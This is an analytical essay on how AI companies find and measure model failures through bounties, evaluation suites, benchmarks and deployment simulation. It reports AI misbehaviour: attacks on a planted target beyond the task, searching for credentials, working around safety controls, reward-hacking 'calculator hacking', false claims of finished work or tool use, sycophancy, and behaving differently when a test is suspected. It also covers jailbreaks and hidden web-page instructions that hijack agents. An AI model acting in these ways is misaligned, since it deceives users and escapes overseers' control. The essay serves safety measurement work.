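The costs have been modest. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its Claude model. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, or about 18 cents per chat. Only one team used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline one, and two got through all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. The number of chats shows how much effort the attackers made, which the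 bounty payments alone would not show.

OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. For biological risks, it invites selected researchers to private programmes. This compromise makes sense in terms of expected harm. A screenshot of a rude reply may attract attention, but the reply does little damage, while instructions for a biological weapon could do a great deal even if only one person got them.

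### Do unpaid failures go unreported?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies' bounties are too narrow and should cover almost any failure that could do substantial harm and that the user could not reasonably have avoided, including jailbreaks that release dangerous information. Without payment, fewer people will look for such failures and report them.

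The essay doesn't count the failures that went unreported, which would be hard to do. It does note that many people already look for failures and post them on Twitter for fun. If a bounty excludes a failure, the company may therefore first hear about it from a viral post. In that case, narrow bounty scopes would lead to more of the public embarrassments that companies rush to fix.

The essay also objects to OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least 50% of the time. It points out that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. The same reasoning applies to hijacked agents. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and the attack works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks 100 of them. This attack falls far below OpenAI's threshold, but it hijacks more agents than one that works every time on a page that only 20 agents read.

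OpenAI has a practical reason for a threshold, because its staff need to reproduce a failure to confirm it and to check that a fix has worked. With a 1% success rate, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. The rule may also be less strict than it sounds. The essay quotes OpenAI's detailed rules as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A fairer test might combine the success rate with the number of agents likely to meet the attack, so that an attack with a 1% success rate could qualify if enough agents were likely to meet it.

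The essay proposes that companies start paying for reports of false answers once these are so rare that internal tests no longer find new ones, and pay more as they become rarer. This is a sensible use of a bounty, because a company may need a lot of outside help to find the last few false answers but needs none while its own tests still find hundreds.

### Payment and repair

An award reflects how much one more report is worth to the company, not how much the company wants to fix the failure. Google may pay nothing for reports of false answers because it already has plenty of examples, while spending heavily on training to reduce them. Companies also learn about failures in other ways. Anthropic lists its jailbreak bounty alongside filters for jailbreak attempts and outside firms that monitor public forums and black markets. A jailbreak that one of these firms found first would not appear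 in the bounty's payments, however quickly Anthropic fixed it.

Some awards protect the company more than its users. OpenAI's safety bounty covers leaks of proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and Google pays for attacks that steal a model's parameters. These payments are reasonable, but using them to rank harms to the public would be misleading.

The rules also favour failures that are easy to fix. For failures outside the safety bounty's listed categories, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the top award of $7,500 is for reports that include recommended steps or mitigations. In the security bounty, OpenAI pays extra for good reports and says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and develop a fix. So even if failures reported through bounties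 were fixed sooner than others, it might be because they were simpler and better documented.

The programmes' rules and announcements don't give times to fix. The nearest figure is Anthropic's disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will cut this deadline to 30 days for serious flaws in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. That risk is a good reason to hurry, unrelated to publicity, and it applies to jailbreaks too. But the deadline doesn't show how quickly Anthropic fixes its own models.

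Information about rejected reports is just as scarce. Quinn found that OpenAI's safety bounty had made two awards, averaging $500, within days of its public launch. The essay later counted six awards in all, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right without a record of what OpenAI rejected. A count of rejections would not be enough, since a high number might only reflect many worthless AI-generated reports. The essay recommends that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. If they also published the date of each fix and the number of duplicate reports, outsiders could check whether failures found by many people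 were fixed before those that earned the largest awards.

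## What do safety evaluation suites test?

A company pays a bounty for a failure once, but it can test every later model for the same failure, and a bad result can block a release. The company is therefore more likely to fix failures that its evaluation suite covers than ones it doesn't, so its choice of tests partly determines which failures it fixes first.

### How tests get into a suite

Many tests start from a company's own rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes harmful prompts in 16 areas of the company's usage policy and in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of them. It refused none of the acceptable prompts on the same sensitive subjects, which test for needless refusals. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the share of harmless replies rose to 99.53% and needless refusals rose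 to 0.34%. Both figures are shares of prompts, so they depend partly on how many prompts Anthropic wrote for each area.

Other tests start with an expert's concern. Anthropic's policy specialists describe an imaginary user with a goal and some tactics, and another Claude model plays that user in a long conversation. The company's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations each. In some, the user asks for ordinary-looking help, such as sorting posts or fixing code, and only gradually reveals a plan to deceive people. This approach can catch a failure that has never happened in public, but only if an expert thinks of it.

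Companies also borrow tests from outside researchers. Anthropic looks for demographic bias with a 2021 academic benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models). One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests, so a contest entry can become a test long after the contest ends.

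Companies also build tests from their models' own failures. OpenAI's main content-safety tests, the Production Benchmarks, use conversations based on real ones that its existing models had not handled well.

### How a past failure becomes a lasting test

A regression test checks whether an old fault has come back. To make one, a developer saves the input that caused the failure and the conversation before it, and defines what would count as failing again. The developer then runs the test on each new version of the model, and should run it several times because replies vary. The test should also include rewordings of the input, because a fix may work only for the original wording.

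OpenAI's test of factual errors uses ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake. It measures how often a new model repeats the flagged mistake and how often it makes any mistake. A model that repeated none of the old errors but made as many new ones would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A developer can also test for the general weakness behind a failure. An incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a secret string. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second string in the surrounding test equipment, which the model was not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts.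 GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises aimed at this test, so the result is some evidence of a general improvement. The company also warns that this zero rate doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Tests made from old failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a developer builds a test from prompts the old model failed, the old model will fail nearly all of them and the new one about 5%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks, where older models score lower partly because the prompts were written to defeat them. OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt to each model, which makes the comparison fairer.

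Few of these tests are permanent. OpenAI has dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models almost always pass, and Anthropic has retired a cybersecurity benchmark for the same reason. Such tests no longer show which new model is better, but they could still reveal that an old failure had returned. The GDELT Project found that routine updates sometimes undo fixes, so companies have good reason to keep running old tests privately after they stop publishing the scores.

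### What public benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well researchers already knew and understood the risks:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with tests defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New forms of a risk that researchers expect | 33 |
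| Problems well documented in other research but usually left out of safety tests | 5 |
| Risks that nobody has anticipated | 2 |

The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate. A known risk can be dull or striking, so the 81% is not direct evidence of a preference for memorable failures. But somebody has to notice a failure before it becomes a known risk, so if striking failures are easier to notice, benchmarks of known risks will contain too many of them.

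The benchmarks also rarely measure severity. Of the 210, 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels in a principled way, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. In the others, the levels come from the developers' judgement or from a language model, or have no stated basis.

A pass/fail rate can mislead because it gives a minor failure the same weight as a reply that helps someone plan an attack. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies slightly less often than the earlier Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%), and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injection but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many replies like this as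 failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

The format of a test can affect the result as much as its subject does. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long simulated conversations on the same subject, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed use single exchanges, which would miss failures that build up over a conversation.

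### Weighting test results by real use

A benchmark may contain as many questions about hate speech as about sex, although users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real chats

The formula multiplies the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing by the share of real queries that fall into the same category. The paper's example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. For sexual content, the model refused 80.6% of test prompts, and 5.93% of real queries were in this category, so the result is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115.

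| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Calibrated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 11 |

These figures correct an error in the paper's main table, which swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence but leaves the prevalences in place. Applying the formula to the printed numbers therefore gives 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, which do not match the printed results. The figures in the paper's appendix are in the right order and fit the formula.

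The calibrated frequency for sexual content is about a thousand times that for self-harm. Most of the difference comes from demand, because queries about sexual content are 119 times as common. The rest comes from the refusal rates. These all look fairly high, but the model answered 19.4% of the test prompts about sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The four categories come in the same order for all 20 models in the appendix, though none of the models is recent.

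A company that ranked failures by calibrated frequency alone would put self-harm last, which could easily be the wrong decision. A sexual story written for an adult may do no harm, while a reply that encourages suicide could contribute to a death. By these figures, self-harm should come first if one self-harm failure does more than about a thousand times as much harm as one sexual-content failure. Many people would think it does, so a company that put self-harm first would not necessarily be giving in to publicity.

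The formula also assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts. The test prompts are meant to be refused, but many real queries about sex or violence come from novelists, patients or students, and a model should often answer them. In those cases, the formula counts a good answer as a failure. It can also miss failures, because a distressed person may reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, which short test prompts don't capture.

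Part of the ranking would hold even if errors of this kind were large. Self-harm would move above hate if the model failed on about 14% of real self-harm queries instead of 2.2%. That is plausible given how much worse Fable 5.1 did in long conversations, although Fable 5.1 is a different model and the test was hard. But even if every self-harm query led to a failure, there would be 500 failures per million queries, compared with 1,200 for violence, so self-harm could overtake violence only if the violence figure were much too high.

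WildChat's users may also differ from the public, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Many categories have no good prevalence figure to put into the formula. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of scams, blackmail and similar criminal uses of AI remain limited.

### Adding severity and the number of users

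Yu and colleagues account for severity by estimating the yearly legal cost of copyright failures for a platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries. They multiply 3.65 million queries a year by a 1% share for jailbreaks that ask for copyrighted text, a 0.6% failure rate on those jailbreaks, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and average damages of $31,591. The result is roughly $14,000, which they present only as an order of magnitude. The 1% is the weakest number because it is the share of all queries that use a jailbreak on any subject, not only those that ask for copyrighted text. Estimating legal costs makes severity explicit but leaves out any harm that nobody sues over.

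In another example, they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the estimate attributes 59% of this use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. Several of the inputs are assumptions, but the comparison shows why OpenAI might reasonably give a failure higher priority than a smaller company would if its model failed just as often.

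### Tests for agents

Agents can delete files or send money, so their failures may do more damage than a bad reply. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 safety benchmarks for agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Thirty-four run in a simplified, isolated environment, and only five use a more realistic or live one. Twenty-four measure safety without checking whether the agent does any useful work, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score.

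The benchmarks differ in what might lead an agent to misbehave. In 13 of them, someone has hidden malicious content in what the agent reads, and in four the user openly asks for something harmful. Eight have no attacker but give the agent an incentive to break a rule, nine involve several agents, and six look at the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting being shut down. For everyday mistakes, many benchmarks cover the misuse of tools, such as emailing the wrong person. Very few cover reliability, such as whether one early error spreads through a long task or whether a small change in wording makes the agent behave less safely.

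Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance, though four benchmarks are too few to rule out modest agreement. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks test different things. A model may refuse a criminal's request and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. But a company that relied on only one benchmark might conclude that its agent was among the safest when it would rank near the bottom on another.

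### Do companies rely on public benchmarks?

The gaps in public benchmarks matter less if companies set their priorities by other means. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in companies or universities. Those in industry said their safety evaluations used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never really found out whether anyone was using it. Another suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

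Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gives each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expects developers to train new models on the prompts once they are public. The others said they lacked the time, money or incentive to update theirs regularly.

Five people, found mostly through the interviewers' contacts and social media, can't represent the whole industry. The system cards also show that OpenAI and Anthropic run some public benchmarks, though a company can publish a score without acting on it. If the interviewees are typical, the 81% figure is a better description of what researchers publish than of what companies use privately. Tests based on user logs could include many more everyday failures, but outsiders can rarely see those tests.

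### How the system cards compare with ordinary use

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, give a partial view of these private suites. In August 2026, OpenAI reported scores for violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore and sexual content, and its card for GPT-5.5 also covered harassment. Anthropic's categories overlap with these but also include child safety, disordered eating, political bias and elections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which describes an older model, instead reports broader measures, including the safety of replies to text and to images, safety in several languages, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals.

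The four WildChat categories above together make up at most 6.9% of queries, so at least 93% were about something else. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a similar early figure from Anthropic: in more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5, no safety filter passed the conversation to a less capable model. Much of each safety suite therefore concerns a small part of ordinary use. This is easy to defend where the harms are severe, but it means that readers can infer little about most conversations from a good safety score.

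The cards contain some tests for ordinary failures. Besides testing for factual errors that users flagged, OpenAI checks whether a model falsely claims it has finished a coding task, has checked its work or is still working in the background. On these tasks, which OpenAI chose to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sheahan's team found false promises of background work among the mundane failures in ChatGPT conversations, so at least one of those failures has its own test.

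Some tests have a clear link to a public incident, but others do not:

| Test | Known origin | Link to a public incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on a planted target | Hugging Face incident | Stated by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: unwanted contact between agents | Hugging Face incident | Stated by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: sycophancy | The April 2025 update to ChatGPT | Added after the rollback |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance and mental health | An update in October 2025 | Suggested only by timing |
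| OpenAI: factual errors | Conversations that users flagged | None stated |
| Anthropic: harmful requests | 16 areas of its usage policy | None stated |
| Anthropic: demographic bias | Academic benchmark from 2021 | None stated |
| Google: text and image safety | Google's safety policies | None stated |

The mental health tests are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI created them for an update it launched on 3 October 2025, less than two months after the lawsuit over a 16-year-old's death. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility for a teenager's death but promised to improve its replies to users who show signs of crisis. This suggests that the lawsuit may have prompted the tests, but researchers were already studying emotional reliance before April 2025, so OpenAI might have created them anyway. Anthropic also tests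 for sycophancy and for how its models handle conversations about self-harm. It may be responding to OpenAI's troubles, or it may simply consider the subjects important.

These origins suggest that incidents lead to new tests, at least at OpenAI, but that many tests have more routine sources. They don't show which test results lead to the most work on fixes. To find that out, outsiders would need to know which scores can block a release and how much effort goes into improving each one.

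### Does a stress test have to resemble ordinary use?

OpenAI warns repeatedly that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. It adopted these prompts because recent models did so well on the earlier ones that the scores could no longer show much progress. Difficult prompts are better than ordinary ones for comparing two models or finding a rare, severe failure. A random sample of ordinary conversations would usually miss a rare failure, so it could not show whether a new model was better. If an old model failed on 100 of 1,000 difficult prompts and a new one on 50, the improvement would be clear.

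A stress test can't show which kind of failure is most common. In OpenAI's August results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on gore and 93.4% on self-harm, but the prompts about gore may have been harder, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that gore should be fixed first. Anthropic tells readers not to compare scores between subjects in its long-conversation tests because it grades each subject by different rules.

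An improvement on difficult prompts may also fail to carry over to ordinary ones. A company can check this only after release or by simulating ordinary use, and checking is harder when models behave differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its own results. A replay of real work should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI ran such a replay on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before it released Astra.

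## How can a company measure how often its model fails?

To measure how common a failure is, a company needs a random sample of real conversations and a way to recognise the failure in them. It can take the sample from its own logs once the model is released. Until then, there are no logs of the new model, and stress tests are a poor substitute. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about harassment, but OpenAI's graders found harassment in only 0.063% of its replies in ordinary use.

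*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI simulates deployment before releasing a model to estimate how often it will fail in real use.

### Deployment simulation, step by step

1. **Sample past conversations.** The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
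2. **Regenerate the reply.** The new model answers that message, with the earlier conversation in view.
3. **Audit for new failures.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the graders.** For each known failure, including any that the audit has just found, the team writes instructions that a language model will use to recognise it. The instructions then stay the same, so that later counts are comparable.
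5. **Forecast.** The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that failure.
6. **Check after release.** The team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It looks at whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The sample contains what users actually asked, so nobody has to guess which prompts will cause trouble. The replays are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

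### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as lying about using tools. The team made its forecasts for the first three models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release. It revised them after the release, once it had improved the simulation but before it looked at the real rates.

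Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the difficult tests in OpenAI's system cards, which use prompts that caused failures in the past. Both methods covered nine content categories over three releases. In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

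Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation is right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven, which is a much less impressive lead. But the extremism result shows that a test every model passes can miss a rise in the real failure rate. With GPT-5.4, that rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies while the test score stayed perfect. GPT-5.4 also passed every difficult prompt about nonviolent crime. An estimate based on that score put the real rate at 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4.

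The 12 out of 13 figure also depends on hindsight, because before release a company knows only which rates are predicted to change a lot, not which ones will. By the rounded figures in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in ten of those 12, but the real change was that large in only seven. A prediction of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the change will happen.

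The simplest possible forecast is that every failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. This is a tougher comparison, and the simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, while the simulation had errors of its own.

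The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Previous model (no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
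| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools, but its forecast for made-up facts was far off. The overall comparison depended on a few common failures like these. Leaving out made-up facts would have put the simulation ahead on average, and leaving out lies about tools would have put it much further behind. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, so a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or about 7.

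The real rates are useful even where the forecasts were poor. Made-up facts were 87 times as common as unsafe help with self-harm, and the three most common failures in the table are all ordinary kinds of dishonesty that rarely make the news.

These are rates per reply, and a rate per conversation would be higher. If a conversation has ten replies and each has an independent 0.322% chance of containing a made-up fact, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00322)^10, or 3.2%. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week is a rate per user. A company has to convert such figures to the same unit before it can rank them together.

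### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum instead of searching, then behaves as though it had searched. A user may trust the answer more because they think it came from a web page. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what its trainers intended.

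The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no existing category covered it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and the failure was fairly common, which made it easier to find.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a calculator-hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a company that trusted the forecast would have expected a steep fall and thought the problem was nearly solved, but the rate more than tripled.

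To find the cause of such errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using conversations people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools worked. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the simulated rate in the worst category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

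Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts for failures that involve tools should be much better. OpenAI can check this after each release.

### Forecasts in newer system cards

OpenAI now includes some simulated rates in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would be flagged as possible harassment before any safeguards intervened. OpenAI warned of "sometimes significant biases" in these estimates. The simulation showed more made-up facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

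Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the company wants to predict, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This second model can run commands in a copy of the original code and look up how similar tools responded in the past. Williams and colleagues tested the simulation by having a judge pick the real session from a pair. When the second model had all this help, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it had less help, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

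Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff through both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at level 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
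| Flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra's mild failures, which include overstating success, were over 200 times as common as its serious ones. Both kinds became rarer overall, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested (last row of the table). When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, so it could suspect a test without mentioning it. The simulation was also somewhat less realistic than the best earlier one, since the judge picked the simulated Astra session only 42.6% of the time.

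Other disclosures use words instead of numbers. Anthropic's summary of its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company reports "rare" cases of the model working around safety controls and "very rare" cases of a related problem. Readers can't tell whether "rare" means one task in a thousand or one in a million.

### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

A grader can count only the failures it has instructions for. OpenAI's search through conversations in which the user's mood got worse (see the first section) can find others. Sheahan explains that the AI judges look for what might have upset the user, without being given a list of failures. They quote the evidence, then group similar cases. As a check, the judges compared three models using only the conversations. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, which matched users' complaints that GPT-5 was less warm.

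The method can suggest where to look for failures, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Even if breaches of OpenAI's rules are twice as common in conversations where the mood gets worse, most breaches could still be in other conversations. Suppose that the mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. That makes two breaches in the 100 conversations and nine in the other 900, so searching only the 100 would miss nine of the 11 breaches.

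It also found some harm to people outside the conversation, though largely by luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because the message sounded distressed, so it might have missed a similar scam written in a cheerful tone.

Anthropic has measured a kind of harm that users often enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's values, or lead the user to act against those values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

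Sharma and colleagues had an AI model rate each conversation and checked its ratings against human labels. Anthropic reports that, in one week in December 2025, severe potential to distort reality occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, values in one in 2,100, and actions in one in 6,000. Mild cases of each were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. These rates measure potential harm because the team worked from single conversations and usually couldn't see what users did next.

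In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, and some of them said they regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, so a search for unhappy users would probably miss them.

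The rated conversations also show why a random sample matters. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't say whether Claude's behaviour caused the rise. The people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also have had fewer basic errors to report as the models improved, which would make other problems a larger share of the feedback.

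### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a company checks *n* randomly chosen replies and finds no failures. The true rate, *p*, might still be above zero. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that gives a 5% chance of no failures, by the same formula as for repeated red-team attempts:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of *n* replies contains no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100,000 replies, this upper bound is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. If the product produces a billion replies a week, a failure at that rate would happen 30,000 times a week. For a sample of 1,000 replies, the bound is 0.3%, which would allow up to three million failures a week.

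The rule works only if the grader would recognise any failure in the sample. Auditors looking for unknown failures can't assume this, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases. That limit is nearly seven times the 0.0004% that the simple rule would have given.

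### When most alarms are false

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when the failure is rare. Suppose that a failure occurs in one reply in 100,000. The grader catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent replies (its false-alarm rate). In a million replies, the results would be:

| | Real failures | Innocent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 |
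| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

The grader raises 111 false alarms for every real failure it catches. A company that counted all 1,009 flags as real failures would think the failure was about 100 times as common as it is.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the count:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

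Here the corrected rate is (0.001009 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.11% and the company still used 0.1%, it would get about 12 in 100,000, or 12 times the true failure rate. It is safer to have people or a better model read the flagged replies, which is practical because there are only 1,009 of them, rather than a million.

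OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the one in this example. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000, so its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.0037%. But even a rate of 0.003% would mean that about four in five of those flags were wrong. The monitor for coding agents has had this problem. According to OpenAI, every alert at the monitor's most serious level in real traffic has been a false positive.

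Checking forecasts after release doesn't expose this kind of error, because the same grader does both counts. If it wrongly flags 1,000 replies in every million, the forecast and the count after release will both be near 1,000, and the forecast will look accurate. False alarms can also hide a change in the failure rate. If the real failures in the example doubled from 10 to 20 per million, flags would rise only from 1,009 to 1,018.

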